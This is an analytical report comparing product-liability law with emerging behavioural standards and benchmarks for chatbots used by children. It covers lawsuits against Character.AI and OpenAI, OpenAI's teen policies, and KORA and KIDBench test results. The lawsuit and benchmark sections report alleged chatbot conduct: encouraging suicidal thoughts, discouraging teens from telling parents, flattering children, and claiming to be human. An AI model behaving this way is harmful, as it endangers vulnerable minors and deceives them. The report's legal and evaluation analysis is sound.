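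The court held that passing the test was relevant but did not rule out punitive damages, because Riegel knew the test was unreliable. The court also rejected Riegel's argument that federal law overrode the award, since a manufacturer could obey the federal standard without selling a fabric it knew to be dangerous.

Congress had by then written a similar principle into the Consumer Product Safety Act. Under 15 U.S.C. 2074, compliance with CPSC rules does not "relieve any person from liability" under state law. The same section bars the use of the agency's failure to act on a product as evidence in such a suit. If obeying a mandatory rule is not a full defence, following a voluntary standard can hardly be one. Compliance usually counts as evidence of care, but that evidence is weaker when the family can show that the test was bad and the manufacturer knew it.

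But the litigation was a slow way to make pyjamas safer. Riegel had faced about six suits over flannelette between 1960 and 1967 and still chose to wait for a federal requirement. By the time the court ruled in 1980, federal rules on children's sleepwear had become stricter and Riegel had stopped making the fabric, so the ruling cannot have caused either change.

### IKEA's dressers

The IKEA suits show a more direct link between payment and design. Three families sued after IKEA's Malm dressers killed their two-year-olds between 2014 and 2016. They argued that IKEA had refused to meet F2057, the voluntary American stability standard. IKEA had previously said that it designed its dressers to meet European standards and that the American one was voluntary, Retail Dive reported. It also argued that the parents were negligent for not anchoring the dressers to the wall, according to Consumer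 Reports.

IKEA agreed in December 2016 to pay the families $50 million. MPR News' *Ikea to pay $50M to Twin Cities family, 2 others* (2016) reports that it also agreed to meet the voluntary standard, F2057, and spend more on warning the public. The families' lawyers said in Furniture World's *Ikea Dresser Tip-Over Cases Settled, says Feldman Shepherd* (2016) that IKEA would sell only dressers that met or exceeded the standard's 2014 edition.

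That promise bound IKEA to a voluntary standard seven years before a stronger edition became binding on everyone, but it did not strengthen the standard itself. The lawyers said all other American manufacturers already met F2057, so the settlement only brought IKEA up to the industry's level. That level was too low to protect a climbing child. The settlement also came six months after the recall, when IKEA had already stopped selling the models involved.

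The second settlement was about the recall. Jozef Dudek, aged two, died in May 2017 under a Malm dresser that IKEA had recalled the year before. His parents belonged to IKEA's loyalty programme, so the company had their contact details, but they never received a warning, according to Consumer Reports' *Ikea's $46 Million Settlement in Furniture Tip-Over Death Sends Message to Companies*. IKEA paid them $46 million, almost three times what each of the earlier families had received. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), their lawyer said the sum was larger because IKEA had failed to alert owners effectively after the recall.

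Consumer Reports says the recall covered 17.3 million dressers, although the first announcements put the number at 29 million. By June 2019, IKEA had refunded only 400,000 returned dressers, about 2% of the total. It had also sent out about a million free wall anchors since 2015. Marietta Robinson, a CPSC commissioner at the time of the recall, called IKEA's efforts "absolutely abysmal" and doubted that the second settlement would change much.

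Even large payments may not lead a company to change a design. The two settlements came to $96 million, or about $5.50 for each recalled dresser. If a more stable design cost more than that per dresser, the payments alone would not have justified the change, though the recall and the bad publicity added to IKEA's costs.

The suits may have influenced the standard more through the families than through the payments. Some of the bereaved parents helped found Parents Against Tip-overs, and the Dudek settlement required IKEA to meet with the group. The Dudeks also gave $1 million to three consumer organisations for work on tip-overs. Two of those organisations and the parents' group later supported the stronger version of F2057 that the CPSC made mandatory in 2023.

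### Is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies was an early test of whether product law covers chatbots. The company ran Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters, most of them created by other users. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that his long and intimate conversations with the characters had led to his death (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

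Product law often imposes strict liability, so if the app is a product, its maker can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions it contained. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that Setzer's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

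Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, goes through the rest of the ruling:

- Garcia could argue that the company was negligent and had failed to warn parents.
- She could also pursue a claim of deceptive marketing, based partly on characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and characters that insisted they were real people.
- Google could be liable as the maker of a component, since it had allegedly contributed to the underlying model.
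- The judge dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Goldman, a critic of the ruling, thinks the distinction between an app's design and its content is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This is a serious problem for behavioural standards. The judge cited missing age checks and reporting tools, which are easy to classify as design. But a rule that a chatbot must not discourage a child from confiding in a parent is about words, so breaking it is less clearly a product defect. A court could still count the company's choices of training methods and settings as design, because they affect which words the chatbot produces. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend of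 courts extending design-based analysis from social media to AI.

Garcia's case settled, so no jury tested the allegations. Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so lawsuits were at most part of the cause. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and plaintiffs must compete with its other creditors. Other families with claims against small chatbot companies may therefore try to sue the larger firms that supply the models, which makes the ruling on Google important.

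### Raine v. OpenAI and the federal inquiry

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI released the model without enough safety testing. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its response to the suit, the company argued that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

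This defence resembles IKEA's argument about wall anchors, because both companies pointed to instructions that the family or user had not followed. The defence is weaker when the maker could have predicted that many people would ignore the instructions. In a 2018 Consumer Reports survey, 73% of American adults had never anchored furniture at home. Similarly, a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can expect some of them to break its terms.

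In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC used its power to gather information for studies, so the orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Through an inquiry like this, the FTC can obtain some of the same records as discovery would produce, without waiting for a family to sue. But it can't use the inquiry to compensate anyone or order a design change. For that, it would need to bring a case or write a rule.

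### When a published standard becomes a promise

A company that publishes a behavioural standard makes a claim to customers about its product. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Most states have similar laws.

Suppose a company states that its chatbot will not engage in romantic role-play with anyone under 18, and parents rely on this when deciding whether to let their children use the chatbot. If the chatbot often breaks the rule, a state can sue over the statement, even without a law on role-play. The state must show that the statement was misleading and would matter to parents, but it does not usually have to prove that the chatbot injured a particular child.

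The same reasoning applies when a company says it follows an outside body's standard. Before F963 became mandatory, a toymaker that printed "meets ASTM F963" on a box was making a claim about the toy, even though no law required it to meet the standard. An AI company that publicly adopted the Youth AI Safety Institute's expectations would be making a similar claim.

New Mexico sued Meta, arguing that the company had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act, and in August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

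Eight states used this approach against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts under consumer protection law. They also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, as Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports. None of their allegations has yet gone to trial:

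- OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and the chatbot then used the trust this created to reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice.
- It coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.
- It encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling parents or friends, according to Arizona.
- OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

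The states want penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT works. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models share human values. That demand goes far beyond child safety and may make the suits harder to settle.

OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives the most detailed account of its defence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. It says the teenage version has safeguards meant to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, and that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks. It also says that almost nine in ten teenage users turn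 to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

An average is a poor measure of chatbot use by the minority of teenagers who may be at most risk. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on a chatbot and one spends five hours, the average is still under 13 minutes.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern earlier events. The states reply that it is far from clear that the new version is safer. In the week before the suits, Common Sense Media reported that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. The group's institute takes money from the OpenAI Foundation, so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh. But its finding concerns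 the product in October, and the states still have to show that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading when it made them.

Deception law also gives companies a perverse incentive to publish less, because doing so can reduce their legal risk. A company can replace "our chatbot will not" with "we aim to", or keep its detailed rules private. Legislatures can counter this by making companies publish. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires an operator to maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm and put its details online, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). An operator that publishes a reassuring protocol and does not follow it could then face claims for both breaking the law and misleading the public.

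### Meta's settlement, and its limit

On 26 August 2026, days into a trial in Oakland, Meta reached the largest settlement so far over children's safety online, with attorneys general from nearly every state. They had alleged that Instagram and Facebook had features that encouraged children to use them compulsively, and that Meta had misled the public about the risks. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, and a separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

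A judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment the same day and gave Meta six months to make the product changes, PPC Land (2026) reports. A consent judgment is a court order that both sides have agreed to, so the states can ask the court to enforce it. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

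- By default, they can use the apps for only two hours a day and not at all between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits.
- Meta must hide the number of likes and offer a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.
- It must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.
- It must use age assurance to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13.

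The order also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to the states. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the audits will apparently be confidential, so parents may never see the results. Critics told them that the settlement does not cover features such as infinite scroll and relies too much on parents.

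The order has many elements of a mandatory standard, including numerical limits and outside checks, but it binds only one company, so a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit can open another app. It also does not cover the whole country. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that New Mexico had already won its own case and that Florida's attorney general refused to join because he thought the terms were too weak.

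The states tried to deal with this in the settlement. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap become subject to equivalent duties and comparable payments, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour, its night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and it must pay the states about $5 billion more. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt what it calls "this new standard". It has a commercial reason to want its rivals under the same limits, but it would owe the extra payment if they agreed. None of those rivals signed the settlement, so the states need their cooperation, more lawsuits or new laws.

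OpenAI has similarly said it wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company facing a lawsuit has an obvious reason to prefer this, but the point is sound, because a strict settlement with OpenAI alone could send teenagers to chatbots with fewer protections. IKEA's case was different because its settlement brought it into line with a standard that its rivals reportedly already met.

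### Cause, evidence and the right to sue

Families can usually prove what caused an injury more easily when the product is a dresser or flammable pyjamas than when it is a chatbot. In the IKEA cases, it was clear that a dresser had crushed the child, and the dispute was about who was to blame. Suicide usually has several causes, and a lonely or depressed teenager may talk to a chatbot more because of the same distress that later leads to harm. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI will probably argue that the people in the states' examples were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. Deception claims largely avoid this problem, but the penalties go to the state rather than to the family.

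Evidence of what happened is often better in chatbot cases than in older product cases, because a conversation can leave a complete written record. No one recorded how Lee Ann Gryc's pyjamas caught fire, so an expert had to make a copy and set fire to it. But one conversation does not show how often the chatbot fails. To learn that, a court needs a large sample of other users' conversations, which the company holds and can reasonably seek to withhold to protect those users' privacy. Reproducing the failure is also harder than with pyjamas, especially if the company has since replaced the model.

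The right to sue over a broken rule, rather than an injury, is broader for consumer products than for chatbots. Any interested person, including a business or charity, can ask a federal court to enforce a CPSC safety rule after giving 30 days' notice. State attorneys general can do so too. This right does not cover voluntary standards, and the CPSC has no rules on chatbots' behaviour. California's SB 243 lets people sue only if a violation has injured them, but they can then claim at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs. The minimum helps families whose losses are real but hard to value in money. A parent or campaign group that finds a chatbot breaking the rules before any child is harmed cannot sue under SB 243.

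## Who writes behavioural standards for AI used by minors, and what they say

Companies that sell chatbots have written most of the rules on how those chatbots should behave with minors. OpenAI has published several since late 2025. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, wants to write standards for every company's products. International bodies have written broader guidance.

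### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. On 18 December 2025 it added the Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- Teenagers' safety comes first, even at the expense of other goals.
- The model should steer teenagers towards support offline, from people and services they can trust.
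- It should treat them as teenagers, without talking down to them or handling them as adults.
- It should be open about what they can expect from it.

Only the first commitment ranks one goal above another. Suppose a 16-year-old asks what happens if someone mixes alcohol with a particular drug. Refusing to answer might be condescending, but answering in full might mean treating the teenager as an adult. The first commitment favours caution but doesn't specify how much to tell the teenager.

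Under the principles, the model should also take extra care with self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexual role-play, explicit or graphic material, drugs and dangerous activities, eating disorders and body image, and requests for help hiding unsafe behaviour. On these topics, ChatGPT should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to turn to someone they trust offline. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

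The most precise clauses concern role-play and how human the chatbot may seem. The December version already told models to avoid immersive romantic role-play with teenagers, CDO Magazine reported. OpenAI tightened the rules in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes several clauses from the updated text. With a user under 18, the model should not:

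- suggest that it has personal feelings for the user
- imply that it has a body, for example by describing physical actions
- claim to be conscious or sentient
- enable first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if nothing in it is graphic or explicit.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. It should also avoid terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). An OpenAI representative said the model should not call itself a friend either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

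Some of these clauses are nearly as clear as a product test, because anyone who reads a reply can tell whether the chatbot has called a teenager "sweetheart" or claimed to be conscious. The clause on emotional dependence is the vaguest, since dependence can build up over weeks of conversation without any single reply that clearly encourages it. That clause also covers the behaviour closest to what Megan Garcia and the Raines alleged in their lawsuits.

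OpenAI seems to have chosen its limits on human-like behaviour largely by reasoning about what might go wrong. Allison Mishkin, its head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that staff had identified "the hypothetical cues that a model could give" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it. ASTM committees, by contrast, usually start from the CPSC's records of deaths and injuries. OpenAI's approach can prevent a harm before anyone has recorded it, but outsiders have more difficulty judging whether the company picked the cues that matter most.

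The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. In a statement that OpenAI published with them, the association's chief executive called for "a more protective approach for younger users". OpenAI's announcement nevertheless treats everyone from 13 to 17 as one group. The timing suggests some outside pressure, since CDO Magazine reported that 42 state attorneys general had sent a letter the week before urging technology companies to protect children better. OpenAI had probably been drafting for longer than a week, so the letter is unlikely to have shaped the text, but the wider threat of regulation may have encouraged OpenAI to write it.

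OpenAI applies the teenage rules to users who say they are under 18 and to those its age prediction model classifies as minors. If the company is unsure, it defaults to the teenage version and lets adults prove their age.

### A statement of intent

OpenAI says the principles "reflect our intended model behavior". It has also written that the Model Spec is partly a target, and that the company does not claim its models already follow the spec perfectly.

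A manufacturer that certifies a toy under F963 states that the toy meets the standard now, whereas a company that publishes a target for its AI's behaviour can miss it without having said anything false. That makes a deception claim harder to prove. The company may be less careful in its advertising, though. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for Teens as having "stronger built-in safety protections", which a parent could reasonably take as a description of the product on sale.

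A target can still be useful. Staff can train and test a model against it, and outsiders can tell whether bad behaviour came from a bad rule or from the model breaking a good one. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that it loves them, readers can see from the published text that OpenAI itself considers this a failure.

### How a prompt turns a rule into a decision

OpenAI's second text is for other companies. The Teen Safety Policy Pack, released in March 2026, is a set of written policies that developers can use to filter what teenagers see or send. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six areas:

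- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent role-play
- age-restricted goods and services.

Each policy is a prompt for a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. OpenAI designed the pack for gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can download and run. Many older classifiers learned a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule meant retraining them. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's model instead reads the developer's policy each time it classifies text, so a developer can change the rule by editing the policy.

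Suppose a developer runs a homework app, and a 15-year-old asks its chatbot to pretend to be her boyfriend and say that it missed her. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer has already chosen the policy on romantic or violent role-play, which defines what counts as a violation.
2. The app sends the classifier that policy together with the girl's message.
3. The classifier compares the message with the definitions and returns a label, such as "violates the policy".
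4. The app acts on the label. It might block the message, have the chatbot decline kindly, or just record what happened.

The policy only determines how a message is labelled. The developer decides what to do about it, which can be hard because most messages are harmless. Suppose one message in 1,000 breaks the policy, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. An app that blocked every flagged message would block about ten harmless messages for each one that broke the policy, while an app that only recorded them would not protect anyone at the time.

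The cylinder in the small-parts rule also turns a norm into a yes-or-no test, but every laboratory that uses it gets the same result. A classifier's result depends on the wording of the policy, the version of the model and how much of the conversation the developer includes. The amount of conversation matters because a message that looks harmless alone may be the fiftieth a lonely child has sent that evening.

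The pack also leaves out some of what OpenAI expects of ChatGPT. The Under-18 Principles list self-harm first among higher-risk topics, but none of the pack's six policies is specifically about it. Emotional dependence is missing too. Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of everyone.AI, which advised on the pack, said her group had written its own first policy on exclusivity and overreliance. OpenAI acknowledges that the pack does not contain all its internal policies, and calls it a starting point that cannot guarantee teenagers' safety.

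Common Sense Media, which also advised OpenAI, was more enthusiastic. Robbie Torney, its head of AI and digital assessments, said the policies "help set a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". They can only do so for developers who choose to use them. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* specifies the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change the text. This makes it an open standard but a weak minimum, because a developer could delete the strictest line of a policy as freely as strengthen or translate it.

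### What OpenAI proposes for its rivals

OpenAI has also called for industry-wide rules, first in its Teen Safety Blueprint of November 2025 and later in a version for Europe. In the European version, OpenAI asks policymakers to require age-appropriate safeguards and age assurance that protects privacy, and to make AI providers reduce risks to minors "through under-18 safety policies".

As worded, that last proposal would require each company to have a policy but would not specify what it must contain. By contrast, Congress made a single safety standard mandatory for every toy manufacturer in 2008. Under OpenAI's proposal, a companion app's developer could presumably adopt a policy that allowed its characters to call themselves a child's friend, unless the law or a regulator set minimum requirements.

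In June 2026 OpenAI proposed an international institute for young people's AI safety, whose work would include shared standards. Its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) argues that responsibility for safe use should not fall mainly on parents or children. OpenAI would probably benefit from common rules close to its own, since it has already paid to comply with them, but the manufacturers in ASTM had the same interest and still produced some good standards.

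### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute is the closest thing to an outside standards body for AI used by children. Besides writing standards and testing products, it plans to build open-source evaluations that developers can run on their own models. Its annual budget is $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

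The Youth AI Safety Institute models its work on crash-test ratings for cars, but its funding is different. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and they save money when cars are safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's industry funders are Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, some of which could lose customers over a bad rating. Most of its named funders are philanthropic, including the Walton Family Foundation, but its public list does not show how much each gave.

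As a precaution, the institute bars current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations from its board of advisers, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Former employees may serve, and one adviser, John Giannandrea, used to run AI at Apple and at Google. Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, chairs the board.

Its parent, Common Sense Media, also has ties to OpenAI. It advised on the policy pack and worked with OpenAI on a California ballot measure. Torney, who praised the pack, leads the institute's standards and evaluations. These ties could make the institute reluctant to criticise OpenAI, but in October 2026 it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. One harsh rating doesn't prove that the institute is independent in every case, but an institute beholden to OpenAI would be unlikely to issue one.

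The institute has published much less on the standards themselves. In early December 2026 its website said it was still working on defining child-safe AI, and the releases it had listed since its launch were research and product assessments. According to Kauffman's *AI is not your friend*, Geoffrey Fowler, the institute's head of public engagement, has described the effort as in its early stages.

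Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Risk Assessments* lists eight principles for judging products, such as keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. These are too broad to guide product design. For example, "Support Human Connection" means strengthening real relationships instead of replacing them, and a company could not tell from that definition whether its chatbot would pass.

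The assessment of ChatGPT is more specific. It classes five severe harms as "Red Lines" and sets a 95% threshold for each, which ChatGPT missed on three. A numerical pass mark, like the one in the cigarette lighter rule, is a step towards a product standard. But a 95% threshold allows 50 failures in every 1,000 serious conversations. The institute would need to explain why that is acceptable for harms it considers severe, or present the figure as a temporary minimum.

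### Companies that exclude minors, and broader codes

Other large companies rely more on age limits. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18 or over, but it allows other companies to build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Google, by contrast, expanded access that year by offering its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts.

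An age limit is easier to write than a rule on behaviour, but it protects only the children it keeps out. A teenager who gives a false age gets the adult product, which may have fewer protections than one designed for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute calls Claude an assistant for adults, but rated the risk to teenagers who use it as moderate.

Meta's chatbot rules show the risk of keeping such rules private. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, so internal review had not caught a rule that few parents would have accepted. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and it removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 it announced that it would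 suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

International organisations have written broader texts. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children sets general requirements for governments and companies, such as protecting children's privacy and including them in decisions that affect them. The 5Rights Foundation, a British charity, published a *Children & AI Design Code* in 2025, which sets out steps for developers to assess and reduce risks to children.

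IEEE, a professional association of engineers, comes closest to ASTM in its method. An IEEE standard needs at least 75% of ballots returned and 75% of the votes in favour. Its standard 2089, published in 2021, describes how to design digital services that suit a child's age, and builds on principles from 5Rights. The standard came out a year before ChatGPT, and it governs how a company designs and reviews a service. A company could follow every step and still have to decide for itself whether its chatbot may tell a child "I missed you".

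### How the authorship compares with a standards committee

| | ASTM committee | OpenAI's Under-18 Principles | OpenAI's policy pack | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Voting members; producers have no more votes than everyone else combined | OpenAI | OpenAI, with outside advice | The institute |
| Duty to answer objections | Yes, for every negative vote | None stated | None stated | None stated |
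| Who may revise it | The committee, by ballot | OpenAI | Anyone, in their own copy | The institute |
| Cost to a rival of ignoring it | None, unless a law, retailer or insurer requires it | None | None | A bad public rating |

OpenAI consults the psychologists' association, its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and a network of physicians, and it invites public feedback on the Model Spec. But consultation gives outsiders less power than a vote would, because OpenAI can ignore an objection without telling anyone.

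A single author has one advantage in that competitors cannot block a strict rule. At ASTM, a few votes can stop a draft. A committee of chatbot companies might well include several that sell companionship, and those companies would have good reason to vote against a rule that a chatbot must not call itself a friend. OpenAI adopted that rule on its own, eight months after the first version of its principles.

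OpenAI could also drop the rule without anyone else's agreement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values in October 2026, adding some sections and retiring others. When it released an earlier version, OpenAI said it would stop writing a blog post about every update but would keep posting new versions online. A careful reader can compare the versions to find what changed, but no regulator can reject a change the way the CPSC can reject ASTM's revisions to the toy standard.

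OpenAI dedicated that earlier version to the public domain, so anyone may copy it without paying, which is not true of ASTM's standards, such as the one for crib mattresses. But free access gives parents no say in what OpenAI's rules contain.

OpenAI can hold some other companies to its rules by contract. Its usage policies forbid exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content and ban "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". OpenAI says these policies also apply to developers who build applications on its technology. This resembles a large retailer's refusal to stock an untested toy, except that developers who dislike the terms can switch to another company's model or to one they can download and run themselves.

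### Where the texts agree and conflict

OpenAI and the institute agree on the most serious harms. Both oppose sexual role-play with minors and expect a chatbot to direct a child in crisis to human help. Both also think a chatbot should strengthen a child's relationships with other people instead of replacing them. These would be the easiest points to put into a common standard.

The companies disagree much more about companionship. OpenAI lets teenagers talk to ChatGPT about almost anything but restricts how the chatbot may talk about itself and its feelings. Character.AI decided to end open-ended chats for minors. The institute's position is between the two, since it wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT only until OpenAI can make it safe. OpenAI's approach preserves more of the benefits, such as help for a teenager who has nobody else to ask about a worrying symptom. But it requires the model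 to follow subtle rules in long conversations, while removing open-ended chat requires only knowing the user's age.

OpenAI forbids ChatGPT to imply that it has feelings, but lets teenagers choose among voices so that the product feels personal. A warm human voice may encourage attachment whatever the words are, and a standard that covers only what the chatbot says would not address this effect.

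Violent role-play is another difficult case. Read literally, OpenAI's clause would stop a 17-year-old from playing a knight who fights a dragon if the chatbot played the dragon, even if the story had no blood. Many video games rated suitable for teenagers are far more violent. OpenAI may think that a chatbot, which can improvise and adapt to one child, needs a stricter rule than a game with a fixed script. That is plausible, but a standards committee would probably want evidence, and game companies that use chatbots would object.

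The largest conflict is over age. Google admits children under 13 with a parent's involvement, OpenAI sets its minimum at 13 and Anthropic at 18. A ten-year-old, a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old probably need different rules on role-play, privacy and frank information about sex or drugs. Toy standards set different requirements for different ages, and a toymaker can choose which age group to design for. A common standard for chatbots would need similar age bands, and companies would have to estimate a child's age to within a few years, which is much harder than telling children from adults.

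## Whether an AI system's behaviour with children can be tested

A laboratory that shakes a crib 9,000 times in each direction should get nearly the same result from another crib from the same production line. But a chatbot can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, because the software usually picks its words partly at random. A chatbot test therefore estimates how often the chatbot fails, and the quality of the estimate depends on who plays the child, who grades the answers and how many conversations the testers run.

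### How the usual test works

KORA, an independent project, publishes a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models. Anyone can download its code and scenarios. KORA automates the first four steps of the usual process:

1. **Write a scenario.** A model drafts outlines for every combination of 25 risks, three age groups (7–9, 10–12 and 13–17) and ten motives a child might have. With eight outlines for each of the 750 combinations, that makes 6,000. Another model expands each outline into a full scenario.
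2. **Simulate the child.** A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek writes the child's messages.
3. **Hold a conversation.** The simulated child and the chatbot send three messages each.
4. **Grade it.** Another model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5.2, marks the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary. It also grades seven habits, such as flattering the child or claiming human feelings.
5. **Check the grades against people.** Experts grade a sample of the same conversations, and researchers measure how often they agree with the model. Not every test includes this step.

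### What KORA found in models and apps

Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* covers models from nine companies in early 2026. On average, a model failed nearly half of the scenarios. Anthropic's six models had a median score of 75% and differed little. OpenAI's median was 55%, with 53 points between its best and worst models. Mistral's median was 13%. Models did best on bias and hate, which companies have worked on for years. They did much worse on academic dishonesty (16%), emotional attachment to the chatbot (27%) and mental health (28%).

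KORA tested each model twice, and the second time it told the model the child's age. Every model improved, by 26 points on average. The models were therefore already capable of much of the safer behaviour, but did not produce it by default. A standard would have to specify under which of the two conditions a chatbot must pass. A company whose chatbot passes only when given the child's age would also need reliable age assurance.

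KORA then tested 11 popular apps through their normal user interfaces, posing as children aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of the 1,144 conversations failed. Seven apps gave a child advice on becoming closer to a man in his twenties, and ten gave no warning when a child shared their full name, address and school routine. Education apps did better than companion apps and general assistants.

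KORA chose the scenarios because they were risky, and most real conversations are probably about more ordinary subjects, so these figures do not mean that half of children's conversations with chatbots go badly.

In KORA, the best predictor of a model's overall safety score was how often it suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, which accounted for 77% of the variation in scores. For apps, the best predictor was whether the app avoided flattering the child, and suggesting a trusted adult was a weaker predictor.

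This difference may not mean much. Herlin's analysis of models covered only three habits and left out flattery, which might have ranked first there too. Eleven apps are also very few for ranking predictors. The same judge grades both the habits and overall safety, so if it treats a referral to an adult as a sign of safety, the two grades will rise together whatever the effect on children.

Avoiding human-like behaviour was almost unrelated to the models' overall scores. OpenAI's clearest rules for teenagers are about avoiding such behaviour. The result is weak evidence against those rules, because three messages are too few for a child to become attached to a chatbot.

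### KIDBench and other benchmarks

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) present KIDBench, a test of how AI models answer children aged 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions based on what parents and teachers had described online, and put them to 13 models in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with hints in the wording, and with an instruction that gave the child's age. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67. This supports KORA's finding, using different questions and a different judge.

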